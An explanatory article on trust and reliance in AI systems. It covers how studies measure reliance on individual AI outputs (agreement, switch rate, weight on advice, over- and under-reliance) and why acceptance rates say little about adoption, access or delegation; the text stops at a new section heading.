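# Reliance on individual outputs as a measure of trust in AI, and its limits for adoption, access and delegation

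## Trust, reliance and four decisions about AI

Trust in artificial intelligence (AI) is a person's expectation that an AI system will serve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. Researchers in psychology, human-computer interaction and software engineering study it because people may follow a system's errors if they trust it too much or ignore useful help if they trust it too little. Researchers cannot observe an expectation directly, so many studies measure how often a person follows the system's individual answers. The participant sees a case and the AI's suggestion and makes a final decision, and the researchers record whether the decision matches the suggestion. This measures output-level reliance, which is reliance on one answer, suggestion or recommendation at a time. Researchers often use it as a proxy for trust.

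Whether reliance on individual outputs is a good enough measure of trust depends on what someone wants to conclude from it. A company whose staff accept nine in ten suggestions from an AI tool may infer that they will keep using it, give it access to the company's accounts or hand it whole tasks. But these are separate decisions, and people make them using different information and with different things at risk.

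### Trust as an attitude, reliance as a behaviour

Two definitions dominate research on trust in AI. *Trust Us*, a paper that builds a model from both, reports that they come from the two works the field cites most often when defining trust. The later definition is from *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review in which Lee and See treat trust as an attitude. They define it as the expectation that an agent, which may be a machine or another person, will further a person's goals when the situation is uncertain and leaves the person vulnerable. Reliance, by contrast, is the behaviour of acting on what the system says or does.

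Lee and See place trust and reliance in a sequence taken from the social psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein. Beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. A plant operator may believe, after weeks of watching, that an automatic controller keeps a pump at the right rate. The operator comes to expect that it will continue to do so (trust), plans to use it on the next shift (intention) and switches it on (reliance). Lee and See write that trust "guides, but does not completely determine, reliance". Workload, perceived risk, the effort of engaging the machine and the operator's confidence in their own skill also affect the intention, and a shortage of time can prevent the action even when the intention is firm.

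*An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) gives the older definition, which concerns people working together in organisations. It defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, based on the expectation that this party will do something that matters to the person who trusts. The willingness must hold whether or not that person can monitor or control the other party. This definition places trust at the intention, one step further along Lee and See's sequence.

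Mayer and colleagues also separate the willingness to take a risk, which is not itself risky, from the act of taking it. They propose that a person takes the risk only if their level of trust exceeds the level of risk they perceive in the situation. In this model, perceived risk covers factors outside the relationship, such as the size of the stakes. *Trust Us* connects the two definitions similarly, with trust as an intention resulting when a person weighs trust as an attitude against perceived risk. Using the word "trust" only for the attitude, as Lee and See do, is useful because the same level of trust can then lead to different decisions when the risks differ.

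Some philosophers argue that people can only rely on a machine, not trust it, because a machine cannot betray anyone. This objection is about what to call the attitude. People still have expectations about AI systems, and how people act can differ from those expectations.

### Reliance without trust, and trust without reliance

A person may rely on a system they distrust because they have no alternative. Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, interviewed eight computer science graduate students as they compared human and AI explanations of electrical engineering problems. The students doubted the AI's competence, citing invented facts and weak mathematics, but used it heavily because it was available at any hour and nobody would judge them for asking. One student called AI "terrible at math" but said it was the "only option" when stuck at 2 AM.

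Eight interviews can show that such a pattern exists, but not how common it is. The researchers also had only the students' reports and preferences, without a record of their daily use. Their conclusion that trust and reliance may operate independently is therefore stronger than the evidence supports. One student mentioned being able to check the AI's answers in private, and may have relied on the AI partly because of that.

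An employer's instructions can have the same effect as a lack of alternatives. HR Dive reported on a survey of more than 1,000 full-time US workers by the company Howdy.com, in which 75% said their workplace expected them to use AI, officially or unofficially. One in five felt pressure to use it in situations they were unsure about. One in six sometimes pretended to use it, so even workers' reports to managers about their use can be inaccurate.

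ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026) reports results from the 2025 survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. Of the respondents, 84% used AI tools in their development work or planned to, while 46% distrusted the tools' accuracy and 33% trusted it. If the same people answered both questions, at least 30% of them used or planned to use AI tools whose accuracy they distrusted. This can be reasonable, because code that is often wrong may still save time if the errors are quick to find.

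Trust without reliance is easier to overlook, because a record of accepted answers doesn't show it. Someone who enjoys translating poems may expect an AI system to do it well and still prefer to do it by hand. A person writing a speech for a friend's wedding may want the words to be their own. Neither refusal is evidence of distrust. Microsoft's *2026 Work Trend Index Annual Report* (2026) found that 43% of the workers it classes as advanced users of AI said they deliberately did some work without it to keep their skills sharp, compared with 30% of the others. If refusals always signalled distrust, we would expect them to be less common among advanced users. Similarly, the students in Pal and colleagues' interviews trusted their human teaching assistants' knowledge but avoided asking them questions, out of embarrassment or a wish not to be a bother.

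### Four decisions

Reviewers of this research usually describe reliance as a decision people make case by case. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experimental studies, contrasts such decisions with trust, which it treats as a broader impression of a system. The contrast suits experiments in which people judge a series of recommendations. Outside such experiments, people often rely on AI by making commitments that cover many cases at once.

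This section distinguishes four decisions about AI. The first is to follow a single output. Adoption is the decision to start or keep using a tool for a class of cases, most of which the person has not yet seen. Access is permission for a system to read data, use accounts or take actions. Delegation means handing a task or decision to another party, which then settles it without the delegator choosing each step. The table gives the typical situation for each.

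| Decision | What the person knows at the time | Future cases it covers | What the person can lose | Whether the person can reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow one output | The case and the answer, sometimes with reasons to check | None beyond the present case | The cost of one error | Usually, until they act on the answer |
| Adopt a tool | Its reputation, its price and perhaps a trial | A whole class of cases, mostly unseen | Money, time and the sum of errors that nobody notices | They can stop, at some cost, but past errors remain |
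| Grant access | What the permission allows, but not how the system will use it | Every use until the permission ends | Private data, money or records | They can withdraw permission, but often cannot undo its effects |
| Delegate a task | The goal and the other party's record, but not the steps | All the choices within the task | The result, the time spent and any side effects | They can take back unfinished work, but some completed steps are final |

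The rows are not ranked by importance. Following one answer about a drug dose can do far more harm than adopting a tool that sorts holiday photographs. The decisions also overlap, since an AI system often needs access before it can carry out a delegated task. But a person can agree to one and refuse another, so a study of the first decision alone does not measure the other three.

How people gather evidence also depends on whether a system supplies information or carries out actions. Lee and See point out that an operator can observe a system that supplies information, such as one that marks possible targets on a screen, without relying on it. The operator can observe a system that carries out actions, such as one that runs a pump, only by handing over control. Someone deciding whether to follow an AI's answers can compare a hundred of them with the truth before acting on any, but someone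 deciding whether to let it act may have to take some of the risk to learn how large it is. Low trust can then persist because people who don't use the system don't get the evidence that would justify trusting it more.

### What a count of accepted outputs can support

Suppose an office manager at a small firm uses an AI tool to prepare payments. The tool reads each supplier's invoice and drafts a payment with the name, account number, amount and date. The manager checks each draft against the invoice before releasing the money. In one month the tool drafts 200 payments. The manager accepts 196 without change and corrects four. The tool has a setting that would let it send payments by itself, but the manager leaves it off.

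By the usual count, the manager follows the tool 98% of the time and appears to trust it almost completely. The refusal to let it send money suggests the opposite. Mayer and colleagues' rule removes the apparent contradiction. Accepting a draft after checking it exposes the firm to little, because the manager can catch a wrong account number before any money leaves. Letting the tool send payments would expose the firm to mistakes that nobody has seen, possibly including the four that the manager corrected. One level of trust can exceed the first risk and fall short of the second:

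risk of accepting a checked draft < trust in the tool < risk of letting it send.

On this reading, each acceptance sets a minimum for the manager's trust, and the refusal sets a maximum. The minimum may be very low, because even a person with little trust will accept a draft that looks right if checking removes nearly all the risk. Mayer and colleagues make a similar point about co-workers, who can cooperate without trust when they are hardly vulnerable, either because outside controls protect them or because nothing important is at stake. The inequality is only a sketch, since trust and risk have no common unit, and it assumes that nothing else affects the choice.

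The firm's auditors may require a human to release every payment, in which case we can't infer anything about the manager's trust from the refusal. The manager may also expect different things of different functions, confident that the tool copies figures correctly but doubtful that it would notice a fraudulent invoice. Lee and See call this functional specificity, the degree to which a person's trust attaches to particular parts of a system. The 196 acceptances are consistent with all of these explanations.

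A measure is valid when it supports the conclusion someone draws from it. A count of accepted outputs is strongest as evidence of trust when people were free to refuse, stood to lose something by accepting, and could not easily check the answer first. Even then, it is evidence only about the decision they faced, which was whether to accept those outputs. Extending the conclusion to adoption, access or delegation requires further evidence that those decisions correlate with accepting outputs.

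Studies of explainable AI, the field that tries to make the workings of AI systems understandable to people, have measured trust in different ways, with different results. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2022) compares two trust experiments from 2019. In one, Vivian Lai and Chenhao Tan asked people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or deceptive, with help from a machine's predictions. They defined trust as the percentage of cases in which people relied on the prediction, and found that explanations using highlighting or examples raised it. In the other, Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues had people use different interfaces to understand an algorithm's decisions on university admissions, and measured trust with a questionnaire. Revealing the algorithm's inner workings improved people's understanding but did not change their trust ratings.

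One experiment found an increase and the other found no effect, but the results need not conflict. An explanation can lead people to follow more predictions without changing their general attitude. The evidence may look mixed if both results are classed as "effects of explanation on trust". The two experiments also differed in their tasks and explanations, so comparing them cannot prove that the choice of measure produced the difference. Scharowski and colleagues present the comparison as an illustration in a position paper, and base their argument on the definitions. They warn against inferring reliance from questionnaires alone or trust from behaviour alone, and suggest measuring both.

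A questionnaire measures trust more directly than reliance does, but neither a high nor a low score shows whether a person's trust is sensible. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of measures for competent use of generative AI, makes this point about a three-item trust scale whose scores predicted people's intention to rely on AI. To judge whether trust is sensible, researchers also need to know whether it changes with evidence of the system's performance, and whether the person's actions match the risk of the task.

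Software engineering has gone furthest in treating acceptance as trust, perhaps because coding assistants can record every suggestion that a developer accepts or rejects. In *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development*, Baltes, Speith and colleagues (2025) found that employees of companies with a commercial interest in wider use of such tools had equated the two in their work. Of the 13 general software engineering articles on trust in their literature review, only one cited Mayer and colleagues' definition of trust and built on a related model. In information systems, a neighbouring field, 20 of 24 papers used an established model of trust.

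Baltes and colleagues object that time pressure, the task and the likely consequences also affect what developers accept, and that a high acceptance rate may include insecure code that they should have rejected. Both objections would apply if the supplier of the payments tool advertised its 98% as trust. The figure does support the narrower claim that this manager seldom changes a draft. The setting that the manager left off is better evidence of whether the manager would let the tool send money, though the supplier would still have to ask why the manager left it off.

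## How studies measure reliance on a single output

Accepted outputs are easy to count, but researchers also have good scientific reasons to measure behaviour. Participants lose nothing by rating a system as trustworthy, so the rating may reflect politeness or a guess about what the researcher hopes to find. If a study pays for correct decisions, following a wrong answer costs participants money, which gives them a reason not to follow an AI they don't trust. Software can record what participants do in every case, whereas they usually fill in a questionnaire once, at the end. Where researchers know the right answer to each case, they can also check whether the participant was right to follow the AI.

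Miller (2022), in *Are we measuring trust correctly in explainability, interpretability, and transparency research?*, separates perceived trust, which is how people describe their own trust in questionnaires, from demonstrated trust, which they show by relying on a machine when they could have done otherwise. The argument rests on Mayer and colleagues' definition of trust as a willingness to be vulnerable. People accept vulnerability when they let a result depend on a machine's answer, but not when they fill in a questionnaire.

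By the same reasoning, Miller counts behaviour only when the task has measurable results, participants know about a risk, and they have a real choice over whether to rely on the machine. Laboratory risks are usually small, such as losing a bonus of a few cents or some points in a game. Miller accepts these as stand-ins, noting that participants in one game-like experiment set up their own leaderboard and asked to play again without pay. But he warns against applying such results to high-stakes decisions.

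Miller recommends collecting ratings and interviews as well, and does not claim that behaviour is the only correct measure. *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience* defends behavioural measures more cautiously. It treats reliance purely as observable behaviour and does not imply that trust caused it, so researchers can predict and model what people do without assumptions about their state of mind. This position is safer because people also accept answers for reasons other than trust.

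The most obvious of those reasons is that the answer looks right, and one design that Miller recommends removes it. Participants first gain some experience of a system. They then choose, case by case, whether to let it answer or to answer themselves, before seeing its answer. Since they cannot check the answer, they have to choose based on what they expect of the system. Most studies of AI advice instead show participants the answer before they choose.

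### One-step and two-step trials

In a task from *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023), a participant decides whether a hotel review is genuine or fake, with help from an AI system. In a one-step trial, the participant sees the review and the AI's verdict together and gives a single answer. If both the AI and the participant answer "fake", researchers cannot tell whether the AI's verdict affected the participant's answer.

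Schemmer and colleagues therefore used two steps. Each of their 200 online participants first classified a review alone and rated their confidence. They then saw the AI's classification and could keep or change their answer before rating their confidence again. For each of the 16 reviews, the researchers recorded the first answer, the AI's advice and the final answer. They paid participants 5.83 euros for taking part, plus 12 cents for each correct decision, and gave no feedback during the main task.

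The second step gives researchers more information, but it also changes the task. Someone who has committed to an answer has thought about the case and may be reluctant to change their answer. Schemmer and colleagues suggest this could explain why their participants followed so little of the AI's good advice.

There is some direct evidence that the procedure matters. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed an experiment by Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues in which people predicted whether defendants would be re-arrested. One group saw the AI's prediction from the start, and the other made its own prediction first. Fogliato and colleagues had found no clear difference in accuracy between the groups. In the reanalysis, people who predicted first lost less by following the AI too often or too rarely, but were slightly worse at choosing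 when to follow it. A figure from a two-step study may therefore not apply to workplace tools that show their answer immediately, as most do.

### Agreement, switching and weight on advice

The simplest measure is the agreement rate, which researchers can calculate for either kind of trial:

agreement rate = cases in which the final decision matches the AI's answer / all cases.

Agreement is a weak measure of reliance because two competent judges agree most of the time without consulting each other. Suppose a person and an AI system each answer 80% of a set of yes/no questions correctly, and their errors are independent. They will both be right in 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of cases and both wrong in 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, so they agree in 68% of cases even if the person never looks at the AI's answers. If each is right 95% of the time, they agree in 90.5% of cases. Agreement is higher still if they tend to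 get the same questions wrong. An agreement rate of 90% could therefore reflect heavy reliance or none, depending on how good the person is at the task.

Philipp Schmidt and Felix Biessmann built a trust score from the agreement between people's answers and an AI's. The score compares that agreement with people's agreement with the correct answers, so it can detect someone who matches the AI more closely than they should. Miller objects that the score still measures agreement, because participants never choose whether to rely on the AI.

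With a first answer on record, researchers can leave out the cases in which the person and the AI agreed from the start:

switch rate = cases in which the person changes to the AI's answer / cases in which the first answer differed from the AI's.

In the example, the person and the AI disagree at first in 32% of cases. If the person switches to the AI's answer in half of these, their switch rate is 50% and their agreement rate rises from 68% to 84%. Switching is better evidence of the AI's influence than agreement is, but it isn't proof. Some people would change their answer on a second look even without advice, and on a yes/no question, anyone who changes their answer after disagreeing with the AI ends up with the AI's answer. A comparison group that answers twice without advice would show how often people change their answers on their own.

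When the answer is a number, such as a sales forecast, people can also move part of the way. The usual measure is the weight on advice:

weight on advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate).

Suppose a manager first forecasts sales of 100 units, the AI advises 160 and the manager settles on 130. The weight is (130 − 100) / (160 − 100) = 30/60 = 0.5, so the manager has moved halfway to the AI's figure. The weight is 0 if the manager keeps the first forecast and 1 if the manager adopts the AI's.

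*Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* also interprets this number in terms of perceived precision. If people average the two estimates in proportion to how precise they think each one is, a weight of w on the advice implies that they consider it w / (1 − w) times as precise as their own estimate. At a weight of 0.5, the manager considers the two equally precise, and at 0.75, the manager considers the advice three times as precise.

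*Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) points out that the formula breaks down in some cases. It is undefined when the advice equals the initial estimate, because the denominator is zero, and this excludes every case in which the AI confirms what the person already thought. It is also unstable when the advice is close to the initial estimate. For example, if the manager first forecasts 100, the AI advises 101, and the manager ends at 105 after remembering a holiday, the weight is 5.

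Weights can fall below 0 or above 1 with more distant advice too. A manager who starts at 100, sees advice of 160 and ends at 90 has a weight of about −0.17, and one who ends at 170 has a weight of about 1.17. Neither number makes sense as a degree of trust. Researchers can drop such values, cut them off at 0 and 1, or keep them, and the choice can change the average.

Averages can also hide how people use advice. A mean weight of 0.5 may come from people who always move halfway toward the advice, or from people who ignore it half the time and adopt it completely the other half.

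### Whether the person was right to follow

None of these three measures depends on whether the AI was correct, so researchers studying appropriate reliance also need to know the right answer. With yes/no questions, a two-step trial has eight possible outcomes, since the first answer, the advice and the final answer can each be right or wrong. Schemmer and colleagues set aside the four outcomes in which the AI confirms the first answer. If all three answers match, researchers can't tell whether the person relied on the AI or on themselves. If the person abandons an answer that the AI has just confirmed, the change may have nothing to do with reliance.

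They divide the other four outcomes between two ratios:

relative AI reliance = switches from a wrong first answer to right advice / cases in which the first answer was wrong and the advice right

relative self-reliance = right first answers kept against wrong advice / cases in which the first answer was right and the advice wrong.

Both measures run from 0 to 1, and a person who always knew when to switch would score 1 on each. Schemmer and colleagues do not expect anyone to achieve this, because some of an AI's errors follow no pattern that a person could detect.

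The table applies the ratios to three imaginary people who each answer 200 yes/no questions. As before, each person's first answer and the AI's answer are each right 80% of the time, independently of each other. Both are right in 128 cases, only the AI is right in 32, only the person is right in 32, and both are wrong in 8. The three people never change an answer that matches the AI's.

| | Ana | Ben | Chen |
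|---|---|---|---|
| Only the AI is right: person switches | 24 | 16 | 16 |
| Only the AI is right: person keeps own answer | 8 | 16 | 16 |
| Only the person is right: person keeps own answer | 24 | 16 | 32 |
| Only the person is right: person switches | 8 | 16 | 0 |
| Agreement rate | 84% | 84% | 76% |
| Switch rate | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Relative AI reliance | 75% | 50% | 50% |
| Relative self-reliance | 75% | 50% | 100% |
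| Final answers that are right | 88% | 80% | 88% |

Ana and Ben have identical agreement and switch rates, so by either measure they trust the AI equally. But Ana mostly switches when the AI is right, and ends up more accurate than she or the AI would be alone. When Ben and the AI disagree, he chooses the right answer no more often than chance, and he gains nothing from the advice. Chen follows the AI least and does as well as Ana.

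The results from Schemmer and colleagues show why the two ratios should be read together. Half of their participants saw only the AI's verdict on a review, while the other half also saw highlights on the words that had influenced the verdict. Relative AI reliance was 29.59% without highlighting and 38.87% with it, a difference at the border of statistical significance (p = 0.05). Relative self-reliance did not differ significantly, at 71.87% without highlighting and 69.45% with it.

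Participants without highlighting switched to right advice about 30% of the time and to wrong advice about 28% of the time (100 − 71.87). Whether the AI was correct made little difference to how often they switched, much as Ben switches half the time regardless. This suggests that they could not recognise wrong advice, although the researchers took the 71.87% figure as a sign that they could. With highlighting, participants switched to right advice about 39% of the time and to wrong advice about 31%, which is some evidence that highlighting helped them choose.

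The task was hard, and participants classified only about 55% of the reviews correctly on their own. The researchers had picked the reviews so that the AI, normally 86% accurate, was right on exactly half. Each ratio is based on only about four cases per person, because there were 16 reviews and participants' first answers were little better than chance. A single decision can therefore move a participant's score by 25 percentage points. Averages over a hundred people are more dependable, but the scores are a poor measure of any one person's reliance.

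Schemmer and colleagues also asked participants to rate their trust in the AI. People with higher ratings had higher relative AI reliance and lower relative self-reliance, meaning they followed more of both the good and the bad advice. The associations were statistically significant but very weak, with standardised coefficients of 0.06 and −0.05. Highlighting did not change the ratings.

### Following too often, or in the wrong cases

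Judging each decision by its outcome can penalise good judgement. Suppose an AI system is right in 90% of cases, a person is right in 60%, and nothing in a case shows which of them is wrong. The person's best policy is to follow the AI every time. But researchers who score by outcome will record over-reliance whenever the AI is wrong and the person's first answer was right.

Guo and colleagues argue that such scoring has led to contradictory conclusions. In many studies, people with AI advice do better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, which suggests they follow the advice too rarely. But when researchers sort the same decisions one by one, they often find that accepting wrong advice caused most of the harm, which suggests people follow it too often.

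Their solution starts by defining reliance as a probability, without reference to who was right:

reliance level = probability that the final decision is the AI's answer, given that the AI's answer differs from the person's own.

In a two-step trial, the switch rate estimates this probability. Guo and colleagues define the appropriate reliance level as the rate at which an ideal decision-maker would follow the AI. This decision-maker sees the case, the person's answer and the AI's answer, and always picks the answer more likely to be right. A person over-relies if their rate is higher than this level and under-relies if it is lower.

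A person can follow the AI at the right rate but in the wrong cases, so Guo and colleagues divide the shortfall from the ideal into two parts. Reliance loss is what a person would lose by following the AI too often or too rarely, even if they chose the best cases at that rate. Discrimination loss is what they lose by choosing the wrong cases. Guo and colleagues express both as shares of the most anyone could gain by combining the person's answers with the AI's.

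For the imaginary trio, always following the AI, or always following one's own judgment, gives 80% accuracy. If the cases contain enough clues to tell who is right in every disagreement, the ideal decision-maker reaches 96%, a gain of 16 percentage points. The ideal reliance level is 50%, because the AI is right in half of the disagreements.

- Ana follows the AI at the ideal rate but reaches only 88%. Her reliance loss is zero and her discrimination loss is 8/16, or 50%.
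- Ben also follows it at the ideal rate, but stays at 80%. His reliance loss is zero and his discrimination loss is 100%.
- Chen follows it half as often as he should, in cases that he could not have chosen better. His reliance loss is 50% and his discrimination loss is zero.

Ana and Chen are equally accurate but need different help. Chen would benefit from learning that the AI deserves more trust than he gives it. That wouldn't help Ana, who needs clues about which answers to doubt.

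Guo and colleagues applied the method to an experiment in which Gagan Bansal and colleagues gave people AI help with questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test. Bansal and colleagues had suspected that explanations failed to improve results because they made people over-rely on the AI. The reanalysis confirmed that people followed the AI more often than was ideal, but this lowered their scores very little. Most of the loss came from misjudging which of its answers to accept, so efforts to lower people's general trust in the AI would have addressed the smaller problem.

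A reanalysis of Lai and Tan's experiment on hotel reviews, which had measured trust by how often people accepted the AI's answers, compared people who saw how accurate the AI was with people who saw a heatmap of influential words. Both groups had similar reliance loss, the performance lost by following the AI too often or too rarely overall. The first group did better because they were better at choosing when to follow it. The AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little by also using their answers. Accepting nearly everything was close to the best policy, so a high acceptance rate could hardly count as excessive trust.

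The ideal decision-maker's performance is hard to estimate when every case is unique, as with written reviews. Researchers will overestimate it if they assume the ideal decision-maker knew the observed results in advance. Guo and colleagues used this higher estimate for their main results, then checked their conclusions against a lower one obtained by grouping similar cases. The method also assumes a choice between two answers, so it does not yet cover numerical estimates, where people often settle somewhere in between.

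### Alarms and silence

All the measures described so far require the AI to give an answer that a person can accept or reject. But many systems alert the user only when something seems wrong. A heart monitor sounds an alarm, and a program that checks code for security flaws marks suspicious lines. The user of such a system also has to decide what to do when there is no alert.

Joachim Meyer, an engineering researcher, distinguishes compliance from reliance. Compliance is acting on an alarm. Reliance, in his narrower use of the word, is taking silence to mean that all is well and attending to other things. The distinction came from an experiment in *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001), whose results suggested that trust in warning systems might have these two dimensions. In *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, Meyer later developed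 it into a general account of how people respond to warnings.

People may respond less to a system's alerts (compliance) but still assume that nothing is wrong when it gives none (reliance). A nurse who has answered many false alarms, for example, may stop hurrying to the bedside but still expect the monitor to sound in a real emergency. A count of accepted outputs measures only compliance. If a developer fixes nine in ten of the lines that a security checker marks, the log will show those fixes but not whether the developer still reads the unmarked lines, where an overlooked flaw could be more dangerous.

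Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, measured how people responded to both the red and green signals of a warning system. Sixty students played quality inspectors rejecting defective items. Defective items tended to be longer than good ones, but the lengths overlapped. The system showed red for items it classed as defective and green for the rest. Students gained one point for each correct decision, lost one point for rejecting a good item, and lost two for accepting a defective one.

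An inspector in this task rejects items longer than some threshold. One who uses the warnings sensibly sets a lower threshold under a red light than under a green one. The difference between the two thresholds measures how much weight the inspector gives to the system, and it is zero for an inspector who ignores the system. Douer and Meyer could also calculate the best difference for each combination of inspector and system.

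The less accurate inspectors, for whom good and defective items looked much alike, gave too little weight to a system that was right 87% of the time. They separated their thresholds by 2.0 standard deviations of item length, when the best separation was 3.9. The more accurate inspectors, using a system that was right 69% of the time, separated theirs by an average of 0.7, which was the best separation for them.

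This method shows the influence of advice without asking for a first answer, which avoids one drawback of two-step trials. But it needs many decisions from each person (here 50 scored trials with each system) and a feature that researchers can measure and vary, such as length, so it would be hard to apply to hotel reviews.

### Which measures studies use

The table shows how many of the 22 studies in Raees and Papangelis's review report each of these measures. Most studies report several.

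| Measure | Studies | Needs a first answer |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of final decisions | 16 | No |
| Over-reliance | 13 | Depends on the definition |
| Relative AI reliance | 10 | Yes |
| Relative self-reliance | 9 | Yes |
| Agreement rate | 8 | No |
| Switch rate | 8 | Yes |
| Under-reliance | 8 | Depends on the definition |
| Accuracy after an initial disagreement | 5 | Yes |
| Weight on advice | 1 | Yes |

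Of the 22 studies in this group, 20 used two-step trials. Raees and Papangelis were looking for measures of appropriate reliance, so they left out studies that measured only accuracy, agreement or switching. These cruder measures are probably more common among all studies of reliance than in the table.

Studies also calculate over-reliance in different ways, so they can report different rates for the same behaviour. Raees and Papangelis describe an older approach, used by ten of the studies, that counts anyone who ends up wrong after wrong advice as having over-relied. Schemmer and colleagues count only people who were right before they saw the advice. In the example, Ana ends up wrong in 16 of the 40 cases in which the AI is wrong, which is an over-reliance rate of 40% by the older approach. In eight of those 16 cases, she was already wrong before the AI confirmed her answer. Schemmer and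 colleagues would exclude those eight, giving a rate of 8 out of 32, or 25%.

Federico Cabitza and colleagues proposed a third approach, which two of the studies follow. It keeps all eight outcomes and classifies the technology's influence on the person as beneficial or harmful. Cases in which the AI confirms a mistake count as harmful reliance, whereas Schemmer and colleagues leave them out.

The people and tasks in these studies also limit what we can learn from the measures. Twenty of the studies used lay people or online workers, and seven used a simulated AI. In nearly all of the studies, participants chose from a fixed list of answers. Raees and Papangelis note that researchers have hardly begun to develop measures for generative AI, whose output often has no single right answer. For example, someone who keeps two paragraphs of an AI-drafted letter and rewrites the third has neither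 fully accepted nor fully rejected the draft.

### When the right answer is itself a proxy

Even when a decision appears to have a right answer, that answer may not be what matters to the person deciding. Guerdan, Holstein and Wu (2022), in *Under-reliance or misalignment?*, point out that AI systems for real decisions predict recorded outcomes, which are often only proxies for what professionals care about. If researchers score reliance against the recorded outcome, they may mistake sound disagreement with the AI for under-reliance.

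One example comes from decisions about whether to detain defendants before trial. Risk tools predict re-arrest, and young defendants often get high scores because youth is associated with re-arrest. Judges sometimes release them anyway because they regard young people as less to blame. If such a defendant is later re-arrested, researchers will record that the tool was right and the judge under-relied on it. But the judge was also weighing culpability, which the tool does not predict.

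Social workers in Pennsylvania use the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which predicts whether a child will enter foster care within two years. Social workers have said that they override the tool partly because they are concerned with whether the child is safe now.

Guerdan and colleagues describe two further problems, which arise because past decisions shaped the records. The first is that a decision can change the outcome. If a social worker investigates a high-risk family and the support that follows prevents abuse, the record shows no abuse. A model trained on such records will underestimate the risk to similar families. A social worker who rightly investigates one of them against the model's advice will then appear to under-rely on it.

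Second, some outcomes are never recorded. Banks learn whether a borrower defaults only if they grant the loan, and courts learn whether a defendant reoffends before trial only if a judge releases them. Nobody can directly score the cases in which a loan officer refused a loan or a judge detained a defendant. Earlier studies that corrected for these gaps found that human decisions matched the recorded outcomes better than a simple comparison had suggested.

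Guerdan and colleagues make a conceptual argument and do not estimate how often such errors occur. These errors mostly do not arise in laboratory tasks such as estimating house prices, so measures that work well in experiments may mislead in courts and welfare offices. An organisation that sees a high rate of "under-reliance" may press its staff to follow a tool that predicts the wrong thing.

The same problem could arise on a small scale if the office manager's firm scores each draft from the payments tool against the supplier's invoice. A draft that copies the invoice exactly would count as correct, so a manager who refused to release the payment because the invoice looked fraudulent would count as under-relying on the tool.

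## What moves acceptance of an output besides trust

Even a good measure of reliance records only what a person did with an answer. Whether it shows trust depends on why they did it, and a simple rule sets out the main possibilities. A person follows the AI's answer if

A + E > S + B

where

- A is the person's estimate of the chance that the AI is right on this case
- E is the effort they save by accepting the answer instead of checking it or working it out
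- S is their estimate of the chance that they are right themselves
- B is the extra blame they expect if they follow the AI and it is wrong, compared with making their own mistake.

We can express all four in percentage points of accuracy. An E of 8 means the person would give up eight points of accuracy to avoid the work. B is negative for someone who can shift blame to the AI. Few people make this calculation explicitly, but the rule shows how many different reasons someone can have for accepting an output. Only A has much to do with trust, and even A can differ from it, because someone who expects a translation tool to do well in general may still notice that it has misread a particular joke.

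Suppose Dana and Emil both think an AI system is right 85% of the time, but Dana thinks she is right 70% of the time and Emil thinks he is right 90% of the time. If effort and blame don't matter, Dana switches to the AI's answer whenever it differs from hers, while Emil always keeps his own. Dana's switch rate is 100% and Emil's is 0%, although they trust the AI equally.

Effort and blame can reverse both choices. If accepting the AI's answer saves Emil the effort of working out his own, and he values that saving at eight points, he accepts it (85 + 8 > 90). If Dana's employer blames staff more for the AI's mistakes than for their own, and she counts the extra blame as 20 points, she refuses (85 < 70 + 20). An observer who sees only what they accept can tell which side of the inequality is larger but can't work out A.

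### Confidence, difficulty and effort

Self-confidence can matter more than what people know about the AI. In *The Impact and Feasibility of Self-Confidence Shaping for AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Takayanagi, Hashimoto and colleagues (2025) asked 121 online workers to predict whether companies' share prices would rise or fall over three days. Participants read a short summary of a call between each company's managers and analysts. They then moved a slider between −100 (fall) and 100 (rise), saw an AI prediction and set the slider again. The researchers treated the first setting's distance from zero as self-confidence, and randomly varied the accuracy they stated for the AI. The table shows how often people who first disagreed with the AI switched to its prediction.

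| Self-confidence | AI's stated accuracy 51% | AI's stated accuracy 80% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 16.0% | 29.8% | 23.2% |
| Low | 39.8% | 44.9% | 42.3% |
| Average | 26.9% | 36.3% | 31.7% |

People who were unsure of themselves followed an AI that was barely better than chance more often than confident people followed one with a stated accuracy of 80%. The researchers measured self-confidence rather than assigning it, so other differences between the people or cases may explain part of the gap. The slider may also exaggerate the gap, because someone who starts at 5 can cross zero with a small change of opinion, while someone who starts at 90 has to reverse a firm one.

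The researchers also wrote positive, neutral and negative versions of each summary without changing the facts, and found that the tone was associated with people's self-confidence. Wording unrelated to the AI may therefore change how often people follow it.

A harder task usually lowers people's confidence in their own answer and increases the work they save by accepting the AI's. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) treats overreliance as a choice in which people weigh the effort of doing the task or checking the AI against accepting its answer, which takes no effort. In an experiment with 340 people, explanations reduced overreliance more when the task was harder, because reading the explanation was then easy compared with solving the problem. Two more experiments, with 340 and 286 people, varied how much effort the explanations required, and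 the easier ones reduced overreliance more.

Overreliance also fell when the researchers paid more for accuracy. A larger bonus makes checking more worthwhile but gives people no new information about the AI, so trust can hardly explain the result. Some people approve an AI agent's permission requests out of habit, perhaps also to avoid effort.

### Pressure, blame and lack of an alternative

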